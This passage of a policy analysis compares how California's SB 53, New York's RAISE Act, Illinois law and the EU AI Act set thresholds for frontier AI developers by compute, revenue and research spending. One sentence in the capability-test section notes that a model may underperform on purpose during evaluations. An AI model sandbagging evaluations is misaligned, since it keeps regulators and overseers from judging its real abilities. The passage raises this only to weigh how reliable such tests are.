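Reasoning models also get some of their ability from additional training through reinforcement learning. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to pre-training compute, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. They recommended counting only pre-training, partly because developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to repeat the calculation. California's law also counts the later stages. That now looks safer,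 because developers could otherwise shift a growing share of their training to uncounted stages. However, much of the compute in reinforcement learning can go into generating attempts at a problem, many of which the developer then discards. The law has no specific rule for counting those attempts.

A model's training compute depends partly on whether the total includes generating synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for training another. Suppose a developer has a model with one trillion parameters write 5 trillion tokens, then trains a new model with 200 billion parameters on them. Writing the text takes about 10^25 operations, and the training takes 6 × 10^24. The preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests counting both, which puts the new model at 1.6 × 10^25, above the act's threshold of 10^25. The training alone would fall below it. California's list of what counts doesn't mention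 synthetic data. Bommasani and colleagues include this accounting problem among their reasons for not using a compute threshold alone.

Some potentially dangerous models need far less training compute than a chatbot. According to Heim and Koessler, specialized biological tools, such as those that predict protein shapes, generally need about one-hundredth as much as general-purpose models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, therefore had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this threshold made sense, because researchers know less about how such models improve with scale and many more developers can afford to train them. The state laws have no separate threshold for these models.

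### Efficiency gains

Better model designs and training methods steadily reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Heim and Koessler found only a few papers that measure how fast this happens, so the table uses two assumed rates, a threefold and a sixfold improvement each year. It starts with a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Compute needed for the same capability | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
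|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| In one year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| In two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| In three years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, a developer could match its capability in two years with a ninth of that compute at the threefold rate, which is far below the states' threshold and just above the EU's. At the sixfold rate, the developer would need a thirty-sixth, which is below both. The compute needed would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in about 25 months at the threefold rate and about 15 months at the sixfold rate.

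Cost would fall faster than the compute needed, because chips improve too. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing performance per dollar of machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, reproducing the result of a $140 million training run two years later would cost about $8 million at the threefold rate and about $2 million at the sixfold rate. A modest-sized company could then build a model with today's frontier abilities without becoming a frontier developer, so the revenue threshold would never apply to it.

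How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. Toner and Fist, who summarized a series of workshops on regulating frontier AI, write that "frontier AI" can mean models at or beyond the current state of the art, or any model above a certain level of danger. They preferred the first meaning because it directs the government's attention to the models officials understand least. A high compute threshold suits that purpose fairly well as long as new abilities tend to appear first in the largest training runs. The states' definition of catastrophic risk is closer to the second meaning, since the minimum harm it sets doesn't change as models improve, and a fixed compute threshold serves that purpose less well every year.

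Lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient would keep it tied to the same level of capability. Heim and Koessler treat this as the fastest rate of reduction that regulators might need, because society may learn to defend itself against abilities that once seemed alarming. A lower threshold would also cover more start-ups and academic groups. Some companies instead track "effective compute", the amount of training compute that older methods would have needed for the same performance. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now. Someone would first have to choose the measure of performance, and if that measure were a capability test, the disputes over evaluation would return.

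### How many models cross the thresholds

Growing budgets are pushing more models above the thresholds, even though efficiency gains let some capable models stay below them. Epoch AI's list of the largest models, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. It could not rule out that another 22 did too. Twelve developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Only two models are estimated to exceed 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure that Epoch AI labels speculative.

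Most of these estimates are rough. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25. Epoch AI offers no number for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because extra computation at inference changes the usual relationship between scores and training compute. Developers know their own totals, but outsiders often can't tell from public information which companies have crossed 10^26.

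The number of models above that figure is likely to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects this growth under three scenarios, which differ mainly in how much companies invest and how many of them train models nearly as large as the largest.

| Notable models above 10^26 operations | Low scenario | Median | High scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
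| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Assumed cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |

The projection leaves out models that companies never announce, and it counts a base model and its later fine-tuned versions as one model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses the same Epoch AI data and forecasts 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25.

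A few companies may account for many of these models, so the number of regulated developers will grow more slowly than the number of models. But if more than 200 models have crossed the threshold by 2030, some of their developers will probably be well behind the leaders in money and technology. The compute test picks out the best-resourced companies today, but it would then no longer do so, and legislators would have more use for a second test. That test could be a higher compute threshold, a capability test or one based on a feature of the company, such as revenue.

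### Capability tests in the law of 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a capability trigger. A model can be classified as a systemic risk for having "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the best models improve. The threshold of 10^25 training operations, which only creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities, stays fixed until the Commission changes it. For models below the threshold, the Commission's criteria include benchmark results, and a scientific panel can alert it to models that may pose systemic risk. Caputo nevertheless expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because the Commission has limited staff and needs some way to choose which models to examine.

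The three state laws do not use test results to decide whether a developer is a frontier developer, and the two federal bills do not use them to decide which developers are covered. Even the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a dangerous model would apply only to developers that had already crossed the compute threshold.

Once a state law covers a large developer, the company's own capability thresholds apply. Bommasani and colleagues suggested looking for a common standard in the tests that government institutes in the United States and Britain run on models before release, but they doubted that evaluations were reliable enough yet for a legal threshold.

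Watching a model complete a dangerous task is good evidence that it has the ability, but a failed test is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because evaluators may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have underperformed on purpose. A legislature could therefore more safely use capability tests to add models below the compute threshold than to exempt models above it. The EU act allows both, but a provider seeking an exemption has to make the harder case, that its model poses no systemic risk.

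## Revenue compared with other measures of company size

A law that tests AI developers as well as their models can measure the developers by revenue or in other ways. The most developed argument for regulating AI companies instead of AI models uses research spending as its example. California's expert panel was wary of most tests based on company size.

### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose entity-based regulation, in which a frontier AI law applies to a company because of the company's own features, whichever models it has trained. One of their arguments is that companies change more slowly than models. Developers release new models every few months and keep finding new ways to improve them, such as the reasoning techniques that made training compute a weaker guide to ability. They count five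 to ten frontier firms in the United States and argue that legislators with no technical training can keep track of them.

American law treats banks and drugs differently for a similar reason. Regulators assess drugs one by one, because a drug takes years to develop and rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise a bank as a whole, because a breakdown in its procedures can quickly make a safe financial product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like a bank, since its developer has to keep defending it against new attacks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball described a tool that AI supervisors could borrow, the "matter requiring attention". Bank supervisors use this notice to warn a bank that one of its practices could become a serious problem, even though it breaks no rule.

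The rest of the case concerns risks that don't come from any single model. A foreign government could steal an algorithmic secret, such as an unpublished method for training better models, and use it to build its own models. A hostile employee could sabotage a laboratory's safety systems. A developer could use a model only internally, say to trade on financial markets, and the danger would then depend partly on the developer's staff and other software. Two models could also be riskier together than apart, for example if one is a very capable agent with no knowledge of pathogens and the other is a weaker model with that knowledge.

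Rules about models also need to define what counts as a new model. Under SB 53's transparency rule, for example, a developer that adjusts its models every week has to decide which changes are substantial enough to report. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on major capabilities it has discovered in any of its systems, and report big decisions in between.

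These are good reasons to impose duties on the whole company, but weaker reasons to use company size to decide which companies have those duties. A law can apply to anyone who has trained one frontier model and then regulate everything that developer does. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say this hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step. The argument for a company-based trigger therefore depends mainly on the claim that companies change more slowly, which they support with reasoning and analogy but no data. Frontier budgets have grown quickly too, so a fixed dollar threshold would also go out of date, though perhaps more slowly than a fixed compute threshold.

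### A trigger based on research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger uses research and development spending instead of revenue. It covers any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research must be aimed, expressly or foreseeably, at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and adapt or reason at least as well as a typical person. They offer the wording only as an illustration, and suggest that legislators could change the amount or count only spending on compute.

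A spending trigger can apply much earlier than a revenue threshold. Suppose a new laboratory budgets $1.5 billion for research in 2027, releases its first product that November, and earns $100 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028. The sample trigger would cover it from early 2027, when it planned the spending. It would become a large frontier developer under the state laws at the start of 2029, after two years of frontier research.

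The federal FRONTIER Act's test of AI spending is closer to this design, but it counts only past spending. Counting planned spending covers a company sooner, but the regulator has to rely on the company's internal budget. A company that budgeted $950 million and then spent $1.2 billion could delay its coverage until the following year.

Companies already keep much of the necessary data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI is taking over AI research, notes that organisations record research spending for budgets and taxes and can easily separate computing costs from labour costs. According to *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, an online summary of his views, Ball argues that companies are inclined to overstate research spending because it is tax-deductible. He now has an interest in the question, having announced on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean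 Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he would build a policy team at OpenAI.

The tax incentive would probably be weaker for a company close to the threshold, which could avoid regulation by reporting less. Tax records also wouldn't show how much of a company's research went into general-purpose AI. Shared equipment makes this harder to work out. If a developer spends $1.6 billion on chips that both train models and serve customers, it has to divide the cost between the two uses. Assigning 60 percent to research gives $960 million, below the threshold, while 65 percent gives $1.04 billion, above it.

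### The California panel's objection

Governor Newsom's expert panel published its report about three weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper appeared. In it, Bommasani and colleagues divide thresholds into those based on the developer, the cost of building a model, the model itself and the model's impact on the public. They consider generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" for AI at present.

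Measures of company size can miss small organisations that build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has done. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by some conventional measures, such as the number of employees. A law that uses figures for a whole business could also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI, because those figures don't separate its AI work from everything else. The state laws mostly avoid covering such companies because they also have a compute test, which a company that is only experimenting won't meet. The compute test doesn't help them cover a small developer with a powerful model, because its revenue is still below the threshold.

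By default, the panel advises choosing a threshold that matches the law's aim, and it gives revenue and head count as suitable measures if the aim is to encourage start-ups. SB 53 aims both to reduce catastrophic risk and to avoid burdening small companies, and revenue suits the second aim much better than the first.

The panel's criticism applies less to AI research spending, because the panel warned about customary measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry. A retailer's sales, for example, don't count as AI research spending. But a spending threshold would miss a developer that built a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for how the law should deal with those models. They argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

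### How the measures compare

Bommasani and colleagues recommend asking when a quantity becomes measurable, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. For a test of company size, it also matters how closely the quantity tracks risk and how easily a company can change it.

Revenue is the easiest measure of company size to determine and check. A public company has to publish audited accounts, so an outside accountant has already examined its revenue for reasons unrelated to AI. Hiding revenue would also mislead investors, and most companies want to show investors as much revenue as they can. Lawmakers are familiar with the measure, too. The federal Fair Labor Standards Act, for instance, uses annual revenue of $500,000 to decide which businesses have certain record-keeping duties. A private company usually doesn't have to publish its accounts, however, so a regulator might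 have to request them to check whether the company is below the threshold.

Revenue's main weakness is that it measures sales, not research. A laboratory can spend years developing powerful models before it sells anything, and a business with large sales may do very little AI research. Revenue can also fall while use grows. If a developer halves its prices and use rises by 50 percent, its revenue drops by a quarter.

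California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act as first passed both used a training cost of $100 million as their second test. California added it by amendment because critics expected falling compute prices to bring many ordinary models above 10^26 operations. The test would have worked like a compute threshold that rises as prices fall. If a run of 10^26 operations costs $140 million today and prices fall by 30 percent a year, $100 million would buy about 4.2 × 10^26 operations five years from now.

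Costs also vary between developers for reasons unrelated to risk. A company that owns its chips may pay half as much per hour as one that rents them, and Bommasani and colleagues consider monetary cost hard to calibrate across developers. SB 1047 dealt with this by valuing compute at average cloud prices, whatever the developer paid.

A law also has to specify which computation counts toward the cost. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving out repeated computations and discarded versions of a model would let developers exclude much of their work from the total. For example, a developer might spend $60 million on the successful run, $30 million on failed attempts and $25 million on generating training data. Its cost could be $60 million or $115 million, depending on the rule.

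Annual compute spending avoids some of these disputes because it covers all of a company's spending on research compute, including experiments and failed runs. Outsiders can check part of it. Caputo observes that regulators can see which companies are scaling up pre-training by tracking their use of scarce resources, particularly compute and energy. But a data center's electricity bill doesn't show how much of the work was research rather than answering customers' questions. A compute-only measure also leaves out researchers' salaries. That may matter less over time, because *Measuring AI R&D Automation* predicts that compute will take a growing share of research budgets as AI does more of the work.

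User numbers are the most direct measure of how many people depend on a product. The European Union's Digital Services Act applies extra rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and its AI Act treats 10,000 registered business users as a sign that a model has a high impact on the market. But a model has no outside users before its release, and a model that a company uses only internally may never have any. The developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, may not know how many people use it.

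Company valuation is an untested alternative that none of the state laws or federal bills discussed here uses. A valuation threshold could cover a laboratory that has no sales yet but that investors expect to become important. A private company's valuation, though, is based on occasional deals. If an investor pays $100 million for 5 percent of a start-up, the price implies that the whole company is worth $2 billion. That figure may be too high, because the investor may also be paying for special rights that ordinary shareholders don't have. A research division inside a large company has no valuation of its own, and a listed company could drop below the threshold when its share price falls, even if its research continues unchanged.

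The ratings in the table are rough judgments based on these points.

| Measure | Link to risk | When the figure is available | Whether outsiders can check it | How easily a company can shift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Weak; reflects sales and, loosely, reach | After the year ends | Yes for public companies; private companies may have to supply accounts | Hard to hide in total, though timing and group structure leave some room |
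| AI research spending | Fairly strong; reflects efforts to build more capable models | Before the year as a budget, afterwards as a total | Partly; companies keep records but may not publish a separate AI figure | Moderately easily, by labelling research as product or customer costs |
| Compute spending | Fairly strong, but leaves out research staff | Before the year as a budget, afterwards as a total | Partly, through suppliers of cloud computing, chips and power | Moderately easily, by assigning shared chips to customer service |
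| Training cost | Moderate; has the flaws of training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Partly, if the law sets a standard price for compute | Easily, if the law counts only the final run |
| User numbers | Strong for public dependence, weak for theft and internal use | After release | Partly for hosted services, poorly for open models | Moderately easily, by selling through other companies |
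| Valuation | Indirect; reflects investors' expectations | At each funding round, or daily if listed | Yes for listed companies; otherwise only from reported deals | Moderately easily, through the terms of a deal |

Research spending looks like the best company-level measure of who is building powerful AI, while revenue is the easiest to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. But it accepts that imperfect proxies, including compute, revenue and expenditure, are often easier to administer and explain, and more predictable for companies. These advantages help to explain why legislators often accept revenue's weaker link to risk.

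### Requiring both tests or either

The state laws reserve their heavier duties for developers that meet both the compute test and the revenue test. Requiring both covers fewer companies than requiring either one, so it wrongly includes fewer developers but misses more that the law should cover. Suppose a compute test misses 10 percent of the developers a law should cover and wrongly includes 20 percent of those it shouldn't, while a revenue test misses 20 percent and wrongly includes 30 percent. If the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, a law requiring both would miss 28 percent and wrongly include 6 percent, while a law requiring either would miss 2 percent and wrongly include 44 percent. The difference between the two approaches would probably be smaller in practice, because companies with high revenue can more easily afford large training runs.

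Requiring companies to meet both tests protects more of them from unnecessary rules, but it lets a developer avoid the heavier duties by staying below one threshold. Requiring only one prevents this, but it doesn't work with the states' general revenue test, because every supermarket chain with more than $500 million in sales would qualify. An either-or test needs AI-specific measures or another condition that limits it to AI developers.

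Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) suggested a size test for developers of frontier models that either revenue or spending could meet, for example annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. When California's privacy committee amended SB 53 later that month, it used the revenue figure but left out the spending alternative. A company that spent $1 billion a year on research but had little revenue would have met Anthropic's test but not the committee's.

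Anthropic (2026) has since combined the two approaches in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework would cover Anthropic itself and any other developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The hypothetical developers below show how this test differs from the states' test and from Ball and Ramakrishnan's.

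| Developer | State laws: 10^26 operations and $500 million in group revenue | Sample trigger: $1 billion a year on AI research | Anthropic's 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory: 2 × 10^26 operations, $60 million in revenue, $1.5 billion on AI research | No | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up: 1.2 × 10^26 operations, $300 million in revenue, $700 million on AI research | No | No | No |
| Retailer with a small laboratory: 1.2 × 10^26 operations, $10 billion in sales but none from AI, $250 million on AI research | Yes | No | No |
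| Low-cost chatbot company: 6 × 10^25 operations, $800 million in AI revenue, $400 million on AI research | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic's test covers the research laboratory because of its spending and the chatbot company because of its sales. It leaves out the retailer because it doesn't count revenue from outside AI. The start-up falls outside all three tests even though it used twice as much compute as the chatbot company. The drawback of Anthropic's test is that regulators would have to define and check two more quantities, AI revenue and AI research spending, and companies with many products could dispute both.

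*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a law could also have several thresholds and cover any developer that met at least one. One threshold could apply to general-purpose systems and others to specialised systems with particular dangerous abilities. The law would then miss fewer dangerous developers but cover more harmless ones. Regulators could quickly exempt some of the harmless developers, but they would need enough technical knowledge to identify them.

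## Setting the amount and defining revenue

A legislature that uses a revenue test must set an amount and decide what revenue counts toward it. California did both in about two months in the summer of 2025, and New York and Illinois later adopted California's choices.

### How SB 53 reached $500 million

The first revenue threshold in SB 53, $100 million, began as an example in a July 2025 Anthropic proposal, which committee staff at the California Legislature cited for the figure. Anthropic described it only as an amount it had discussed internally and invited start-ups to comment on where the threshold should be. The staff did not estimate how many developers it would exempt. The figure also had a precedent in state law, since *Business and Professions Code section 22589.4*, as reproduced by Public.Law, exempts social media platforms whose controlling business had less than $100 million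 in gross revenue during the preceding calendar year. The July amendment to SB 53 used similar wording.

Under that amendment, a developer below the threshold had no duties. The text of 5 September raised the threshold to $500 million but created a lower tier of duties for every frontier developer. In the table, each developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has no affiliates. "Full" means every duty in that version of the bill.

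| Revenue in the preceding year | Text of 8 July | July amendments | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Full | None | Basic |
| $300 million | Full | Full | Basic |
| $800 million | Full | Full | Full |

The September text removed most duties for developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, and restored some duties for those with less than $100 million.

The public record contains reasons for having a revenue threshold but none for setting it at $500 million. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) is a transcript of the hearing on 11 September, six days after the amendments. Wiener told the committee that he had worked on the amendments with stakeholders and Newsom's administration. Diane Dixon, the vice chair, pointed out that dangerous actors might have revenue below the threshold. Wiener replied that the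 bill shouldn't place the same obligations on start-ups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI, and that companies above the threshold were typically the ones deploying such large models. His reply supports treating start-ups differently, but a threshold of $200 million or $1 billion would also separate a start-up from Google. Nobody at the hearing asked why the figure was $500 million, and the committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

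Committee staff listed the increase among the changes made for opponents, and the staff who wrote the California Legislature's floor analysis listed it without giving a reason. The floor analysis staff expected the Office of Emergency Services to need perhaps a few million dollars a year to administer the bill, depending on staffing, but didn't compare the office's workload at different thresholds. The trade associations at the hearing had objected to the bill's focus on developer size, so they probably didn't propose the figure. It may have come from the private negotiations.

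Legislators could have derived the threshold from compliance costs, for example by setting it so that compliance would take no more than 1 percent of a large developer's revenue. If compliance cost $815,500 a year, the highest published guess for the comparable federal rule, the threshold would be about $82 million. If it cost the $5 million assumed earlier for illustration, the threshold would be $500 million. Either of SB 53's two figures is therefore defensible under some estimate of costs, but the legislature published no such estimate.

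The act contains a standard for judging the amount. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department advises the legislature on the definitions and must aim for a "large frontier developer" category that covers "well-resourced frontier developers". Revenue is only a partial measure of a developer's resources, because it leaves out money raised from investors.

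### How New York and Illinois adopted the figure

New York's legislature originally based its threshold on computing costs, setting it at $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and her office said the agreed version built on California's framework to create a common benchmark for the two states. The switch to revenue changed which developers have the heavier duties. A developer that spent $140 million on computing for one frontier model and earned $200 million a year would have met the original threshold but falls below the new one.

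Illinois then used almost the same definition as New York. The agreement among the three states is weak evidence that $500 million is the right amount, because it came from one set of negotiations in Sacramento. But it lets a developer calculate its revenue once for all three states.

### What counts as revenue

The state laws count the "annual gross revenues" of a developer and its affiliates, but California's act doesn't define the phrase. "Gross" normally means before costs, so a developer that has $600 million in revenue and spends $3 billion counts as large despite its losses.

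Revenue is harder to define when a developer sells through a cloud company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer other firms' models to their own customers and keep part of the price. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps $25. Under American accounting rules, the developer's revenue depends mainly on who controls the service before the customer receives it. If the developer does, it reports the gross amount of $100 as revenue and the $25 as a cost. If the cloud company does, the developer reports the net amount of $75 as revenue.

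The choice between gross and net accounting can substantially change a developer's reported revenue. In an internal memo that news outlets reported in April 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, claimed that Anthropic included Amazon's and Google's shares of sales in its revenue, whereas OpenAI subtracted Microsoft's share. She estimated that this accounted for about $8 billion of Anthropic's $30 billion run rate, which is current revenue scaled up to a full year (for example, one month's revenue multiplied by 12). Dresser was criticising a competitor, and her estimate was not audited. If she was right, net accounting would have reduced Anthropic's run rate by 27 percent, to $22 billion.

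Both companies are far above $500 million by either method, but the choice of method could determine whether a smaller company exceeds the threshold. With the same mix of sales, a developer that reported $600 million gross would report $440 million net. A regulator could argue that "gross revenues" means the full price customers pay, and the developer could reply that the cloud company's share was never its money. Legislators could prevent this dispute by specifying one method. Counting the full customer price would treat developers with equal sales alike, whatever their contracts with cloud companies, but a developer may not always know what the cloud company charged.

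Investment income raises a similar problem. A laboratory that holds $10 billion in cash at 4 percent interest receives $400 million a year. Companies usually report interest separately from revenue, but federal tax rules often include it in "gross receipts", a related term. If the laboratory also had $150 million in sales, its revenue would be $150 million or $550 million, depending on which meaning a court adopted.

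The definition has no geographic limit. Wiener told the committee that the law applies to companies doing business in California, and for those companies the wording appears to count revenue from anywhere in the world. If it counted only sales in California, a developer that made 10 percent of its sales there would need $5 billion in worldwide revenue to reach the $500 million threshold. Worldwide revenue is a better measure of a company's resources and is easier to find in its accounts. However, foreign developers' revenue has to be converted to dollars, and the definition doesn't specify the exchange rate. Revenue of €440 million would be below the threshold at $1.10 to the euro ($484 million) but above it at $1.15 ($506 million).

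Revenue from every line of business counts, not only revenue from AI. Anthropic's 2026 proposal uses "AI-derived" revenue, which is harder to define. Suppose a company adds an AI assistant to its office software and raises the monthly price from $20 to $30. With two million subscribers, the whole product brings in $720 million a year, and the price increase accounts for $240 million of that. Either could be the AI-derived figure, and the $500 million threshold lies between them. A law that used this measure would need a rule for bundled products, and probably another for advertising next to AI-written search results.

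The July amendment counted only the developer's own revenue, and the September text added its affiliates' revenue. This makes it harder to avoid the threshold by dividing a company, but leaves unclear whether sales between affiliates count. Suppose a developer's only sales are $200 million in services to its parent, which resells them to the public for $350 million and sells nothing else. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $550 million. Consolidated accounts, which treat a corporate group as one business, would exclude the internal sale and give $350 million. The consolidated figure is more sensible because the group received only $350 million from customers, but the definition doesn't require it. The wording is also unclear about acquisitions. If a company with $3 billion in revenue last year buys a small frontier developer in March, the developer probably becomes large immediately,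 because its new affiliate's revenue from the preceding calendar year would count.

None of the three states adjusts its $500 million threshold for inflation, but Anthropic's 2026 proposal would. At 3 percent annual inflation, a fixed $500 million threshold would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years, so the law would gradually cover smaller businesses. The adjustment hardly matters for a company growing as fast as the leading AI developers, because a developer whose revenue grows tenfold a year grows by 3 percent in less than five days.

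### The delay in a calendar-year test

The choice of period matters far more for those fast-growing developers. Suppose a developer has already trained a frontier model and starts year 1 with a run rate of $60 million, which grows smoothly, tenfold each year. Its run rate after t years is 60 × 10^t million dollars. Its revenue over a year is the increase in the run rate during that year divided by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.303. In year 1 the run rate rises from $60 million to $600 million, so revenue is $540 million divided by 2.303, or about $235 million. In year 2 revenue is ten times as much, about $2.3 billion.

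The run rate passes $500 million at the start of December in year 1. On 1 January of year 2, the developer isn't yet a large frontier developer, because its revenue in year 1 was only $235 million. By about 20 June of year 2, it has received more than $500 million since January, but the state laws still count only year 1 revenue. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January of year 3, when its run rate is $6 billion. For the 13 months after its run rate passes the threshold, it has no duty under California's act to publish a safety framework or summarize its risk assessments.

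Anthropic has grown this fast. When it announced a funding round in September 2025, it said its run rate had risen from about $1 billion at the start of the year to over $5 billion by August. In February 2026 it said its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. If it reached $1 billion after a year of smooth tenfold growth, its revenue for 2024 was about $390 million. On that estimate, Anthropic would have stayed below the revenue threshold for all of 2025 if SB 53 had already applied. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI speculatively estimates was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The delay didn't matter in practice because the act took effect in January 2026 and Anthropic's 2025 revenue was well above $500 million, but it could matter for the next developer that grows this fast.

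### Three ways to shorten the delay

A trailing twelve-month test would add up revenue over the most recent twelve months and repeat the calculation every month. The federal FRONTIER Act uses a longer window that also moves monthly. A quarterly test would multiply the latest quarter's revenue by four, so with a $500 million threshold, a developer would qualify after any quarter with more than $125 million. A planned-spending test, such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger of $1 billion a year, would use the developer's research budget instead of its sales.

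The table shows how each test applies to the developer in the example. The last row uses an assumed AI research budget of $1.2 billion in year 1.

| Test | Date the developer becomes large | Run rate on that date |
|---|---|---|
| Preceding calendar year, as in the state laws | 1 January, year 3 | $6 billion |
| Trailing twelve months, checked monthly | About 1 May, year 2 | $1.3 billion |
| Latest quarter multiplied by four | 1 April, year 2 | $1.1 billion |
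| Planned research spending above $1 billion | 1 January, year 1 | $60 million |

The quarterly test covers the fast-growing developer only a month earlier than the trailing test. The developer's revenue in the last quarter of year 1 is about $114 million, just short of the required $125 million, so it doesn't qualify until the next quarter ends. The quarterly test is also more erratic. A company with steady revenue of $450 million a year could sign one contract that brought in $50 million immediately. Its revenue that quarter would be $162.5 million, or $650 million annualized, so it would count as large for three months and then drop out. Requiring two consecutive quarters above $125 million would prevent this but delay coverage of the fast-growing developer until 1 July.

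The criteria in California's act for revising its definitions are also useful for comparing the tests. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the Department of Technology must consider whether developers can determine their status before they start training or deploying a model, how complicated that is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The calendar-year test does well on the first two because a developer makes one calculation and its status then usually lasts all year. But the developer may learn its status late. On a plain reading of New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, a developer that qualifies on 1 January needs a current disclosure statement that day, and accountants often take weeks to finish the previous year's books.

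A trailing test gives less warning. A developer that starts a four-month training run in February could qualify as large before the run ends. The test would also be harder for outsiders to check, because even public companies usually report revenue quarterly, not monthly. A fixed preparation period would give developers more warning. If the developer in the example had 90 days after qualifying on 1 May, its heavier duties would begin at the end of July, still five months earlier than under the state laws. Among the tests that use only revenue, a trailing test with a preparation period looks like the best replacement for the calendar-year rule, since it removes most of the delay without letting one unusual quarter decide a company's status.

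The result of the planned-spending test depends entirely on the developer's budget. If the developer in the example budgeted $600 million for year 1 and $2 billion for year 2, it would count as large from the start of year 2, a year later than in the table. If it never planned or spent more than $1 billion in a year, the test wouldn't cover it, even with $2.3 billion in revenue. Outsiders would also have trouble verifying the test's result. Anthropic's 2026 proposal would cover the low-spending developer through its revenue, but it doesn't specify whether "annual" revenue means the last calendar year or the latest twelve months. If it means the calendar year, a developer that grew quickly on a small research budget would go uncovered for as long as it does under the state laws.

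## Which developers a revenue threshold misses or catches needlessly

Under SB 53, a developer's status in 2026 depends on its group's revenue in 2025 and on whether it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The status of the largest AI companies is clear under these two tests, but that of many others is uncertain.

### The tests applied to real developers

Anthropic's revenue is the easiest to check, because the company published its accounts in October 2026 before going public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue of $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.585 billion for 2025. The 2024 figure confirms that Anthropic would have stayed below the threshold throughout 2025 under the calendar-year rule if the act had applied then. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026)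 reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, which doesn't affect the company's status because the threshold is based on revenue.

OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, each take in more than $100 billion a year. Elon Musk controls both xAI and the rocket company SpaceX, which has billions of dollars in revenue, so xAI would count as large under the affiliate clause even if its own sales were small.

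Training compute is harder to establish. Epoch AI's list of large models ends in mid-2025. Its newer tool, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates the total computing capacity of five top developers, but that total doesn't show how much went into any one model. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. They expected other major laboratories to pass that level soon.

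The table combines these figures with Epoch AI's estimates for individual models. "Unknown" means that none of these sources settles the point.

| Developer | Group revenue above $500 million in 2025? | Public estimates of training compute | Status under SB 53 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, $4.6 billion | 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 (speculative) | Large |
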